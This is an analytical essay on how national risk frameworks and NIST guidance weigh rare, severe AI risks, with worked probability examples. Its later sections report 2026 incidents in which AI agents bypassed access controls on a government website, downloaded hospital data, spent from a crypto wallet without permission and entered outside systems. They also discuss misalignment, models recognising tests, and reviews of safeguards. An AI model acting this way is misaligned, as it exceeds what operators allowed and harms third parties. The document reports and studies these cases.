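# Rare, severe AI risks in national risk frameworks, and who bears the harm

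## National risk frameworks and the case for rare AI risks

A national risk framework is a government's method for identifying, assessing, ranking and preparing for risks, or its guidance to organisations on doing the same. Governments have to rank risks because money spent on flood defences cannot also be spent on vaccine stockpiles. The hardest risks to rank are those that are unlikely to happen in a given year but would be terrible if they did.

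Severe AI events are of this sort. They are events that AI causes or makes possible and whose harm would count as a national emergency or worse. An attacker might use AI to shut down a power grid, or many essential services that rely on the same AI model might fail together. Another example is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot readily stop it.

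Since 2021 several groups of researchers have argued that official guidance on AI gives too little attention to rare, severe risks. In April 2022 an anonymous contributor to a US consultation added the argument that frameworks should treat rare disasters as critical because they hurt disadvantaged people most.

### Registers and guidance

Some frameworks produce a register of national emergencies, a list of assessed risks that usually have separate scores for likelihood and severity. Britain makes its register public. The Cabinet Office published the 223-page *National Risk Register 2026* on 14 July 2026, covering the most serious risks facing the country. Officials change the list as threats change. In 2026 they added interference in the democratic process and cyber attacks, as the Cabinet Office announced in *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026). In October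 the Cabinet Office issued a package of measures, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), jointly with bodies including the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre.

Other frameworks are guidance that a public body writes for organisations to apply to themselves. One is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) produced under a 2020 act of Congress. NIST published version 1.0 in January 2023 and is now revising it. The *Executive Summary* (2023) describes the framework as voluntary and offers it to any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI. The framework divides the work into four parts: mapping a system's risks, measuring them, managing them, and governing the whole process by assigning roles and setting policies.

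NIST's framework is voluntary, but Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) point out in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* that insurers and courts may come to expect companies to follow NIST's guidance as part of taking due care, and that regulators sometimes turn such guidance into binding rules.

National registers and the AI RMF prioritize risks differently. With a national register, planners weigh a severe AI event against floods and pandemics when allocating public money and planning time, and they count losses to the whole country. Under the AI RMF, a company decides how much scrutiny its own product deserves, and nobody adds up the results across companies. A danger that arises because thousands of firms depend on one model could therefore rank low on every firm's list despite being large for the country.

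### Likelihood, impact and expected loss

Likelihood is the chance that an event happens within a stated period, usually a year. Impact is the size of the harm if it does. In *Framing Risk* (2023), the opening section of AI RMF 1.0, NIST defines risk as a "composite measure" of the two and leaves open how to combine them. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, had proposed the simplest way in answer to NIST's 2021 request for information, which is to multiply:

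Expected loss = probability × size of the loss

For something that happens many times a year, the number of occurrences replaces the probability.

In a hypothetical case, an automated system wrongly stops a welfare payment 40,000 times a year, and each mistake costs a family £1,000. This is a frequent harm, meaning one that occurs regularly with a small loss each time, and its expected loss is £40 million a year. A severe AI event in the same example has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any given year and would cost £50 billion. Its expected loss is £50 million a year, so on this measure it is slightly the bigger risk. It will look like the smaller one, because after ten years the payment errors will have produced 400,000 cases, with families who can complain and lawyers who can sue, while there is a 99 per cent chance that no severe event will have happened.

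The fairness argument also depends on the term "disadvantaged group", which means people with less income, power, health or legal protection than the average of the population being compared. A family that is poor by British standards can be well off by the standards of the poorest countries, so a finding about who suffers most may change when the comparison moves from one country to the world.

### The passage NIST dropped

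Baum's submission was an early request for "appropriate sensitivity" to low-probability, high-severity risks. Baum also wanted the loss that is multiplied by probability to include losses to society. A firm worth £1 billion can lose little more than £1 billion. If it counts only its own losses from the £50 billion event, the expected loss drops from £50 million a year to about £1 million, because the other £49 billion falls on other people. Baum conceded that many AI developers have no good way to estimate the probability of a novel event, since little or no data exists. They may do better to assess the factors that would make it more likely or more damaging.

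NIST's first sketch of the framework, the *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (dated 13 December 2021), gave effects that are "long-term, low probability, systemic, and high impact" as an example of what makes AI risks uniquely hard to manage. NIST called for "an emphasis on managing the aggregate risks from low probability, high consequence effects", and for work to keep increasingly powerful systems aligned, meaning roughly that they pursue the aims people intend. The aggregate matters because small risks add up across systems. If a thousand AI systems each carry an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster in a year, each operator can reasonably call its own risk negligible, but the country faces about a 1 in 100 chance of at least one disaster that year.

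The Future of Life Institute (2022), a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, thanked NIST for the passage in a letter of 25 January. ACM USTPC, the US technology policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, also agreed with the passage but doubted that a voluntary framework would be enough to create trust in AI.

The initial draft of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (17 March 2022) left out this part of the concept paper. NIST did not mention the cut in its covering notes, although it told readers there that it had left out another part, a scheme of implementation tiers. Traces of the idea remained. NIST listed large-scale harm to the financial system or the global supply chain among its examples, and wrote that for unacceptable risks the question is whether to build the system at all. It also kept a muddled sentence about risks that have a low probability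 in the short term and a "high likelihood for adverse impacts".

### What the commenters asked for

NIST accepted comments on the draft until 29 April 2022. In *Comments on the Initial Draft of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, Schuett and Anderljung (2022) asked NIST to restore the original passage, writing on behalf of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in Oxford. Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022), six researchers affiliated with UC Berkeley, made the same request in *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft*. Both groups cited a precedent in NIST's own 2012 guide to risk assessment, SP 800-30, which has an impact scale on which an assessor can rate an event as having a "catastrophic adverse effect".

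The commenters wanted more than a restored paragraph, which would not tell anyone what to do. Schuett and Anderljung wanted NIST to write or commission guidance on assessing catastrophic risks from AI. They also worried that organisations would go through the required steps for low-probability risks without engaging with them, and recommended internal audit as a check. In notes on NIST's draft, Chris McClean of the consultancy Avanade raised a related problem. Companies design their risk registers to identify losses to the company, so adding AI to an existing register would probably leave out harm to people and society.

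The Berkeley group had a more basic objection to the draft's adaptive approach. NIST had presented the framework as responding to new risks as they emerge, rather than working from a list drawn up in advance. Learning from experience works well when mistakes are recoverable, but Barrett and colleagues argued that adaptive strategies alone are inadequate for known hazards with catastrophic and irreversible effects, because any lessons would come too late to use.

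In a second letter, this time about the draft, the Future of Life Institute (2022) asked NIST to explain how small or unlikely harms add up, and named six ways in which they can:

- Small harms accumulate over time into a major one.
- A severe event that is improbable in any one year accrues probability over many years. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one occurrence in thirty years is 26 per cent.
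- Many copies or users of a system make correlated decisions, with bad results that no test of a single copy would reveal.
- Some harms stay latent until people find new uses for a system or its abilities jump.
- Others compound, appearing only when a second problem occurs.
- Adversarial harms come from somebody trying to make the system fail.

The institute also wanted a category of unacceptable risks that might warrant partial or complete prohibition. It asked organisations to record how they weigh benefits against harms, without subtracting one from the other. Subtracting would let a large expected profit offset a small chance of disaster, even when shareholders would receive the profit and other people would suffer the disaster.

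NIST had listed criteria for prioritising risks, such as impact and likelihood. In one of GovAI's smaller proposals, Schuett and Anderljung suggested adding "optionality", the extent to which a person can choose not to be subject to an AI system. They did not present this as a matter of fairness, but it is also relevant to fairness because people who depend on a public benefit cannot opt out of the software that administers it.

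### The anonymous comment

*Comments on NIST AI Risk Management Framework Initial Draft Paper* (2022) makes the argument from fairness explicitly. NIST received it on the day of the deadline and published it without the sender's name. Most of its three pages concern other matters. The commenter wanted developers to guard a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, as security guidance recommends guarding cryptographic keys. The commenter also proposed a test of "safe shareability", in which an organisation would ask, before starting a project, whether society would be better or worse off once outsiders learned that the technology was feasible. A third proposal was special guidance for systems whose training uses unusually large amounts of computing power and data.

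In two short paragraphs on fairness, the commenter argued that low-probability, high-consequence events have "acute and disparate impacts on historically disadvantaged communities" when they occur, citing COVID-19 as an example. The commenter therefore said that NIST should make such risks "a critical element" of its framework, and that developers of increasingly powerful AI should prioritize guarding against them and their consequences for disadvantaged people.

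This argument has little support as it stands. The commenter gave no death rates by income or ethnicity and cited no studies. The comment uses the pandemic as an example of AI systems whose objectives do not match society's values, but a pandemic is not an AI system, and the reader has to work out the analogy. The comment does describe how AI could lead to discrimination against disadvantaged people, since a thief could use a stolen model to profile minorities before anyone had tested it for bias. That is a real concern, but it looks more like a frequent harm than a sudden national disaster.

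Barrett and colleagues also wrote, in a guidance paper first posted in June 2022 and last revised in February 2023, that "often the effects of catastrophe fall disproportionately on disadvantaged people", and that preventing catastrophe can therefore be part of preventing unfair outcomes. Like the letter-writer, they cited nothing for this. They supplied the practical advice that they thought NIST lacked the resources to write. They took the impact scale from SP 800-30 and added factors that could make an AI failure catastrophic for society, such as correlated failures across critical infrastructure. They also told organisations not to ignore a scenario merely because its probability or consequences cannot yet be measured.

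### What NIST settled on

The second draft, from August 2022, added a different sentence to the section on framing risk, but the lost passage that the commenters had wanted there did not return. UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022) urged NIST to keep the new sentence, and NIST did. Under the final wording, when an AI system presents "unacceptable negative risk levels", for instance where "catastrophic risks are present", "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risks sufficiently.

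This sentence appears stronger than anything in the concept paper, which contained no instruction to stop, but it is hard to apply to rare events. NIST does not define "catastrophic", and in the same section it declines to prescribe a risk tolerance, so each organisation chooses its own. It is also unclear when a catastrophic risk is "present". If a 1 in 1,000 chance per year is enough, the sentence might require halting many advanced systems. If the danger has to be likely, the sentence does not cover the low-probability events that began the discussion. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), a later supplement for developers of the most general systems, offers the interpretation that NIST "strongly suggests" treating catastrophic risks as unacceptable. But it advises setting thresholds against inadequately mitigated risks with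 a "substantial probability" of catastrophic outcomes. Taken alone, that test would permit rare catastrophic risks.

NIST took a more conventional approach to prioritisation. It advised organisations to allocate resources by "assessed risk level and potential impact" and to give the most urgent attention to the risks they judge highest in a given context of use. It gave no special priority to rare, severe events. The UC Berkeley researchers had also noticed that NIST asked for planned responses only to the "most significant" risks in the second draft, after asking for responses to every listed risk in the first. The final version refers to risks that the organisation deems high priority. An organisation may therefore never plan for an unlikely event that it initially scores low.

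In its section on measurement, NIST wrote that harms "may affect varied groups or sub-groups differently" and that the people harmed are not always the system's users. The commenter's whole point was to connect unequal harm with the priority of catastrophic risks, and the section does not do this.

### Four claims

The fairness argument runs together four claims that need different evidence.

1. Risk frameworks give rare, severe risks less weight than they deserve.
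2. Pandemics are a fair precedent for severe AI events.
3. Rare, severe events hit disadvantaged groups harder than other people.
4. A framework should therefore rank such events higher, and record who they hurt.

The history of the AI RMF gives some support to the claim that rare, severe AI risks are underweighted. NIST dropped the passage, and a company that counts only its own losses will understate the harm from a disaster. But an edit to a draft is weak evidence of what governments and firms prepare for. The claim could also apply to guidance for companies but not to national registers, which exist to list severe emergencies.

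Pandemics are a limited precedent for severe AI events. Planners had many past pandemics to estimate from and still made mistakes, and severe AI events offer much less history. Harm may also spread differently. A virus spreads through homes and workplaces, while a failure of the payment system would hurt people according to how much cash they hold and how long they can wait for wages. The unequal effects of COVID-19 alone therefore do not show who would suffer in a banking outage.

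The call for higher priority does not follow from the claim about unequal harm, although that claim may well be true and is the easiest to check against past disasters. If the disadvantaged group in the invented example is the poorest fifth of the population, and it would bear 30 per cent of the losses from the severe AI event, its expected loss from the event is £15 million a year. The wrongly stopped welfare payments fall mostly on the same people. If they bear 80 per cent of that loss, it costs them £32 million a year. A government that ranked risks by harm to the poor would therefore put the payment errors first, even though the severe event is the larger risk for the country and hits the poor disproportionately. The severe event would rank first only if the poorest fifth bore more than 64 per cent of its losses.

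So an advocate of priority has to show that rare disasters are worse for disadvantaged groups than the frequent harms competing for the same money and attention, not only that disasters are unequal. The other half of the fourth claim, recording who is hurt, is much easier to defend, because a record helps planners direct protection and aid even if the ranking doesn't change. Researchers have begun to ask about vulnerability as well as severity. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated the probability and severity of 24 AI risks in a three-round Delphi study, in which participants revise their answers after seeing the group's. The study also treats who is most vulnerable as a separate question.

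## Writing the scenario and estimating its likelihood

Before officials can compare a severe AI event with a flood, they have to define the event exactly. "AI causes serious disruption" is too vague to have a usable probability, because people could argue for years about whether it had happened. A scenario specific enough to have one, even if nobody knows its value, is "a fault in an AI model that most British banks use stops card payments for at least three days within the next five years".

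Britain publishes both its risk register and its method, so readers can trace how the process would handle a severe AI event and see where the event might be left out.

### The British method

The register is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. A department or agency is responsible for each risk and must assess how likely it is and how much damage it would do. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which accompanied the 2023 register, is the fullest public account of how they do this.

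The owner first writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. Without this shared standard, departments might submit scenarios of very different severity. Experts from industry, charities and universities then challenge the scenario and its scores.

To score impact, the owner considers seven kinds of harm: to human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, the international order and the environment. To score likelihood, the owner estimates the chance that the scenario happens at least once within a fixed period. The period is two years for malicious risks such as terrorism, because those threats change quickly, and five years for everything else. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) has five bands:

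| Likelihood score | Chance within the period |
|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% |
| 3 | 1–5% |
| 4 | 5–25% |
| 5 | over 25% |

The owner of a risk such as a storm or an industrial accident can work from data and models. For an attack, officials weigh the attackers' intent and capability against the vulnerability of their targets. Neither approach suits loss of control over AI, because there is no long record of it as there is for storms, and the questions about intent and capability were designed for human attackers.

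Somebody would still have to choose a category, and the choice changes the score. A hypothetical severe AI event with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year has about a 0.5 per cent chance of happening over five years, which scores 2. If officials class the event as malicious, they count only two years, so the chance drops to just under 0.2 per cent and the score falls to 1, even though the annual chance is the same.

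The 2026 register has 95 risks, of which 87 stand alone and eight are linked scenarios. Several of the new entries are digital, including cyber attacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems, an accidental disruption of data infrastructure, and a "digital resilience failure" modelled partly on the global IT outage of July 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* gives some of the scores. Officials put the attack on data infrastructure in the 5–25 per cent band with a "moderate" impact, which here means up to 200 deaths and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds. Although the digital resilience failure has a recent precedent, their estimate for it spans three bands on each scale, from 1 per cent to more than 25 per cent for likelihood and from moderate to catastrophic for impact.

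The magazine also reports that the register labels the 5–25 per cent band "highly unlikely". Officials therefore use the same phrase for extremes they leave out of their scenarios and for risks they keep and score 4 out of 5. Anyone translating an AI company's verbal estimate into a register score should be wary of this ambiguity.

### Three places where an AI event can drop out

The scenario excludes extremes, but the 2026 guide attaches no number to "highly unlikely". An older internal UK government guide, published by the COVID-19 inquiry, does set a threshold for including a risk. Officials generally wanted evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year or, for an attack, credible evidence of intent, capability and vulnerability. (Elsewhere the guide converts 1 in 100,000 to 0.00001 per cent, which should be 0.001 per cent.) That threshold is low enough to admit many severe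 AI events. A bigger obstacle is that officials could also set a risk aside when there was "not enough evidence to be able to assess it". Barrett and colleagues advised companies not to set risks aside for that reason.

Leaving out extremes can also remove most of the expected loss. Suppose an AI model that banks rely on could fail in three ways over five years:

| Version of the failure | Chance | Cost | Expected loss |
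|---|---|---|---|
| Three-day outage | 5% | £2 billion | £100 million |
| Two-week outage | 0.5% | £20 billion | £100 million |
| Collapse of the payment system | 0.05% | £500 billion | £250 million |

A department that chose the two-week outage as its reasonable worst case and dismissed the collapse as an extreme would leave out more than half of the total. These numbers are invented, and in another case the extreme might hardly matter. But the department cannot know whether it matters until it has at least roughly estimated the likelihood and harm of the version it plans to drop. The COVID-19 inquiry criticised planners' reliance on single scenarios for related reasons.

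Planners still have good reason to exclude extremes. A scenario in which everything fails at once gives a hospital manager nothing to prepare for, and planners who chase the worst imaginable case can spend without limit. But the decision about what counts as extreme comes before anyone has estimated the probability, so it tends to follow what people have already seen. Many recent changes to the register came after real events. Officials added the digital outage after July 2024 and the attack on water infrastructure after reported attacks on the sector, and they revised the national power cut after the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. They also removed disruption to Russian gas supplies once Britain had reduced its dependence on them (Defence Online, 2026). These updates are sensible, but an event with no precedent is harder to get onto the register.

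**British officials classify AI as a chronic risk.** A chronic risk is a long-term problem that does damage gradually, while an acute risk is a sudden event that needs an emergency response. The 2023 register left chronic risks out. The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published separately in July 2025, covers 26 of them. Officials wrote that the "systemic and enduring nature" of chronic risks makes the usual probabilistic assessment less effective, so they used workshops and future scenarios instead. The AI entry covers biased decisions, disinformation, job losses, crime, cyber attacks and bioweapons. It has no probability score and does not name loss of control.

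Treating AI as a chronic risk is reasonable for job losses, which don't happen on a single day, but less so for a blackout, which has a date whatever caused it. Officials handle climate change better. They file it as a chronic risk too, but the floods and heatwaves it worsens have their own scored entries in the register. Some AI dangers get similar treatment, because the 2026 guide requires risk owners to show how chronic risks, including AI, affect acute events, so more capable AI can raise the score for a cyber attack. But there is no obvious acute entry whose score loss of control could raise.

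In February 2026, the government was asked in Parliament whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. In the written answer *Artificial Intelligence*, the Cabinet Office minister, Dan Jarvis (2026), did not commit to including them. He replied that the register already refers to AI as a chronic risk, and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology keeps its own AI risk register, which includes loss of control. So the government has written such scenarios, but Jarvis did not say how likely the department thinks they are or where they would rank beside a pandemic. The government was also asked what the science department made of current risk modelling for frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. In an answer also titled *Artificial Intelligence*, Kanishka Narayan (2026) described the work of the AI Security Institute but did not assess the modelling.

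The classified assessment may contain more than the public version, since the government withholds some sensitive risks, but businesses, councils and charities use the public one to plan.

**The horizon is short.** A constant risk of 1 in 1,000 a year looks small over five years and not much bigger over ten. The length of the horizon matters much more if the risk is growing. If the chance is 0.1 per cent this year and doubles annually, the total risk is 0.3 per cent over two years, about 3 per cent over five, and well over half over ten. A planner with a two-year horizon would give this risk a score of 2 and might not reassess it until the next edition.

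In its *Response to the National Risk Register 2023*, the think tank CLTR welcomed the government's decision to assess non-malicious risks over five years instead of two. It also complained that AI was missing from the acute risks, and asked for chronic risks, including extreme ones, to be assessed over 15 to 25 years. A longer view seems right, though a 25-year probability for any AI risk would be little more than a guess. An easier improvement would be to record, next to each score, whether the risk's owner expects it to rise and how fast.

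Some of this may matter less than it appears to, because British planners deliberately prepare for consequences that many emergencies share, such as a loss of power or water. If an AI-assisted attack blacks out the country, the existing plans for a national power outage apply. This argument is weaker for events that do not resemble any single entry. The older guide scored only single events and noted linked or compound risks alongside. An AI failure could hit payments, hospitals and telecommunications at once, and might also disable the tools that responders would use. Unlike a storm, it could also continue while people tried to repair the damage.

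### Switzerland and the United States

Britain's division between acute and chronic risks is one of several possible approaches. In its 2020 national risk analysis, Switzerland's Federal Office for Civil Protection assessed 44 hazards, none of which was AI. Like Britain, it separated deliberate acts from accidents and natural hazards. But it rated deliberate acts by plausibility instead of expressing them as frequencies on the same scale as floods. This avoids false precision but makes it hard to rank a cyber attack against an earthquake.

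The US Congress came closer to what NIST's critics wanted in a 2022 law that asked for an assessment of global catastrophic risks over the next 30 years, six times the longest period in the British register. The research organisation RAND published the assessment in 2024 as *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*. Willis and colleagues covered six hazards: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, severe pandemics, supervolcanoes, and rapid, severe climate change. They considered whether AI could worsen existing dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics, and whether people could lose power over their own affairs to AI systems.

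Using a long time horizon and a short list of extreme hazards keeps AI from being excluded at the start, but it doesn't give assessors a probability. Scientists can estimate the likelihood of an asteroid impact by counting craters and tracking objects in the sky, but they have no equivalent evidence for AI.

### What ten clean years prove

People often argue that the risk of AI causing a national emergency must be small because no AI system has caused one yet. How low an estimate this supports depends on how long the record is.

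Let *p* be the chance of a severe event in any one year, and assume that it stays constant and that the years are independent. The chance of ten years without an event is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

Ten years without an event rule out, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, only annual risks above about 26 per cent. A risk of 26 per cent a year amounts to 78 per cent over five years, which is well within the register's top band, so the record is compatible with every score from 1 to 5. To show from experience alone that a risk belongs in the lowest band, with less than a 0.2 per cent chance in five years, a country would need about 7,500 years without an event.

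The 26 per cent figure is a bound, not an estimate, and nobody should enter it in a register. Laplace's rule of succession, a traditional way to get an estimate, adds one imaginary year with an event and one without. It gives 1/12, or about 8 per cent, but most of that figure comes from the imaginary years.

The calculation also assumed a constant risk, which is doubtful for AI. The nonprofit METR tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. More capable systems need not be more dangerous, because safeguards may improve as well. But if the expected number of severe events doubles each year, next year's expected number is about equal to the total for all previous years. After ten years without a severe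 event, the 95 per cent upper bound on the probability of one next year would then be about 95 per cent, so the planner could learn almost nothing from the clean record.

### Breaking the event into steps

When there is no record of the whole event, planners can estimate the probability of its parts. In an event tree, they list the steps that would have to happen, estimate the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply these probabilities together. Engineers use this method for nuclear plants because there have been too few meltdowns to estimate their likelihood from past frequency.

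The following tree is for a loss of control over AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) within the next five years. The ranges are illustrative.

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Operators of essential services give AI agents wide control of their systems | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| If so, an agent takes a seriously harmful action that its operator did not authorise | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| If so, operators fail to stop it before the harm reaches other organisations | 0.01 | 0.1 |
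| If so, the disruption becomes a national emergency | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| **All four steps** | **0.0025%** | **1.35%** |

None of the individual ranges is absurdly wide, but together they produce a high estimate 540 times the low one, and the two span three of the register's five bands. The low estimate is equivalent to about 1 in 200,000 a year, half the old entry threshold, so an official who believed it could leave the risk out, while one who believed the high estimate would score it 3.

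The score can depend on which kind of midpoint the planner uses. Multiplying the ordinary midpoints of the four ranges gives 0.202 per cent, which only just scores 2. Multiplying the geometric midpoints (the square root of the product of the low and high figures) gives 0.06 per cent, which scores 1. A planner who reports only one of these numbers hides that choice from the reader. The ordinary midpoint is usually better for calculating an expected loss, because the high possibilities contribute most of the loss.

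The tree is still worth drawing because it shows where more knowledge would help. The estimate for stopping the agent has the widest range in ratio terms, with a high figure ten times the low one. If exercises with real operators could narrow that estimate to 0.03, the total would run from 0.0075 to about 0.4 per cent and span two bands instead of three. More precise forecasts of how many companies will adopt AI agents would barely change the result.

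Two common mistakes make an event tree's estimate too low. One is to treat linked steps as independent. An agent capable enough to cause serious harm may also be harder to stop, so the figure for the third step has to describe such agents rather than the average one. If the right figure were 0.3, the high estimate would rise to about 4 per cent. The other mistake is to overlook routes to harm. This tree covers agents that run essential services, but leaves out an agent that escapes from a company's own test environment. To check for both mistakes, an assessor can ask an outsider to add branches, and can look for a long chain of small numbers with no stated reason why each one stays small after the previous step has happened.

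### Asking experts

The numbers for the tree usually come from asking experts. Structured elicitation is a set of precautions for collecting their estimates. The organiser defines the event precisely enough that everyone answers the same question, and collects estimates privately so that junior people do not copy senior ones. Further rounds may follow, as in the 272-person Delphi study of AI risks. In some versions, the organiser also asks questions with known answers and gives more weight to experts who do well on them.

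The wording of a question can matter as much as who answers it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al.) reports a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Other respondents were asked a narrower question, about the same outcome happening because people could not control advanced AI, and their median was 10 per cent. The narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one that contains it, so at least some of these answers were not firm beliefs that respondents already held.

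Forecasting panels combine subject experts with people who have a record of accurate predictions, sometimes called superforecasters. For *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), Karger and colleagues ran a tournament in which both groups spent months exchanging arguments. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 at about 2 per cent, while the median expert put it at 12 per cent. Few participants changed their estimates during the tournament. The superforecasters had the better record on ordinary questions, but those resolve within a few years, and it is not clear that their skill extends to an event that has never happened.

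A forecast is more useful for a national register when it has a defined event, an annual probability and a stated condition. *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) is an example. The median biology or biosecurity expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent a year. The estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if AI models could match a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems, and fell back to 0.4 per cent if there were also safeguards on the models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders.

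Over the two years Britain uses to assess malicious risks, these estimates come to about 0.6, 3 and 0.8 per cent, or scores of 2, 3 and 2. They cover an epidemic anywhere in the world, so Britain would need its own estimate. Planners can still use them because they cover one kind of severe AI event, show what would make it more likely, and estimate how much two protections would reduce the risk. But they became outdated quickly. Most of the experts had expected models to reach the virologists' level after 2030, and testers found one that had reached it in 2025.

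When experts disagree this much, the choice of averaging method becomes a policy decision. Suppose five people give 0.1, 0.2, 2, 5 and 20 per cent. The median is 2 per cent, which scores 3. The mean is about 5.5 per cent, which scores 4, and most of it comes from one person. It would be wrong to discard that person's estimate as an outlier or to let it set the national score without explanation. The register should show the spread, and the owner should find out what the person who gave 20 per cent believes that the others do not.

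### The incidents of 2026

Safety engineers also study precursors, which are smaller events that begin the same way as a disaster. Near misses between aircraft kill nobody, but they show how often the first protections fail. In 2026, AI companies began to publish reports of such events.

Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that by mid-October OpenAI had described 19 cases of its AI agents acting in ways nobody had authorised. In one, an agent got around access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Its written reasoning included doubts about whether this was ethical. In another, an agent made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet it did not have permission to use.

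Anthropic described four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) traces all four to security tests from the same outside partner. The tests told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The company considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and notes that the models stuck to their exercises and did not hide what they had done. But Anthropic also found that its model Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real.

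These cases are direct evidence about the second step of the tree. Agents take actions their operators have not authorised, including on systems outside the company, so planners can no longer treat this as speculation. But the second step requires *serious* harm, and the cases provide much less evidence about whether operators would fail to contain it or whether a country would face an emergency.

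The number of incidents alone is little help in estimating the chance of a disaster. If each of OpenAI's 19 incidents had a 1 in 10,000 chance of growing into a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster among them was about 0.2 per cent. At 1 in 1,000, it was about 2 per cent. Nineteen incidents without a disaster are consistent with both rates, and at 95 per cent confidence they rule out only rates above about 15 per cent per incident. This rough calculation also assumes that every incident was equally likely to escalate, but downloading hospital statistics and breaking into a company may have very different chances of getting worse.

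The number of known incidents depends heavily on who looked for them and how. Most of OpenAI's 19 incidents happened in May or June, but the company found or disclosed them only months later. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) says that OpenAI published its first reports under a new disclosure framework in mid-September, so a rise in published cases in the autumn partly reflects a change in reporting. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) describes how Transluce, an outside research lab, came across further activity on federal and state websites, some of which it could not clearly attribute to OpenAI. Even the automated grader that assessed the agent in the hospital case did not consistently mark the agent's behaviour as a problem.

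Anthropic's search shows how the choice of denominator can change the estimate. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought the model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. It had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as severe, so the four incidents give a rate of one in 120 million. Both rates are correct for what they count, but a planner could make the risk look 2,500 times bigger or smaller by choosing between them. The useful denominator would be the number of times an agent had both the access and the opportunity to do serious damage, which neither figure measures.

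The rate also changes because people respond to incidents. OpenAI says it has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring to all of that activity. If these measures work, an estimate based on the spring of 2026 will be too high for future incidents of this kind. It may still be too low for agents that customers deliberately connect to the internet.

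### What companies conclude about their own models

AI companies combine incidents, model evaluations and other evidence in risk reports. A model evaluation tests whether a system can do something dangerous, or whether it tends to when given the chance. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, covers three threats. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a forum post about the report, lists them as misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. Misalignment here means that an AI system pursues aims people did not intend.

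The misalignment section resembles an event tree written in words. Anthropic argues that its models are "unlikely" to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment pervading a model unnoticed is "very unlikely", and that safeguards would be "likely" to prevent most kinds of catastrophe. It also names ways it could be mistaken. For example, models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, which would make good behaviour in tests weaker evidence about behaviour elsewhere.

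A risk register needs numerical likelihoods, and verbal estimates are hard to convert into numbers. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) called the risk from misaligned autonomous actions "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the company rated the overall risk from misalignment "low". That sounds like an increase, but the risk could have doubled or risen a hundredfold. In the British register, "highly unlikely" can mean a one-in-five chance.

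Outside review helps with some of this. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes gave METR's view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They put less trust in the safeguards and the training, did not think the report came close to ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They called their review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

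METR had more access when it examined whether AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic, and it reached a similarly mixed view. In February, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported its earlier claim that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. By November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. The public cannot check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, and much of that evidence could plausibly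 be read in several ways, even by people who had seen it.

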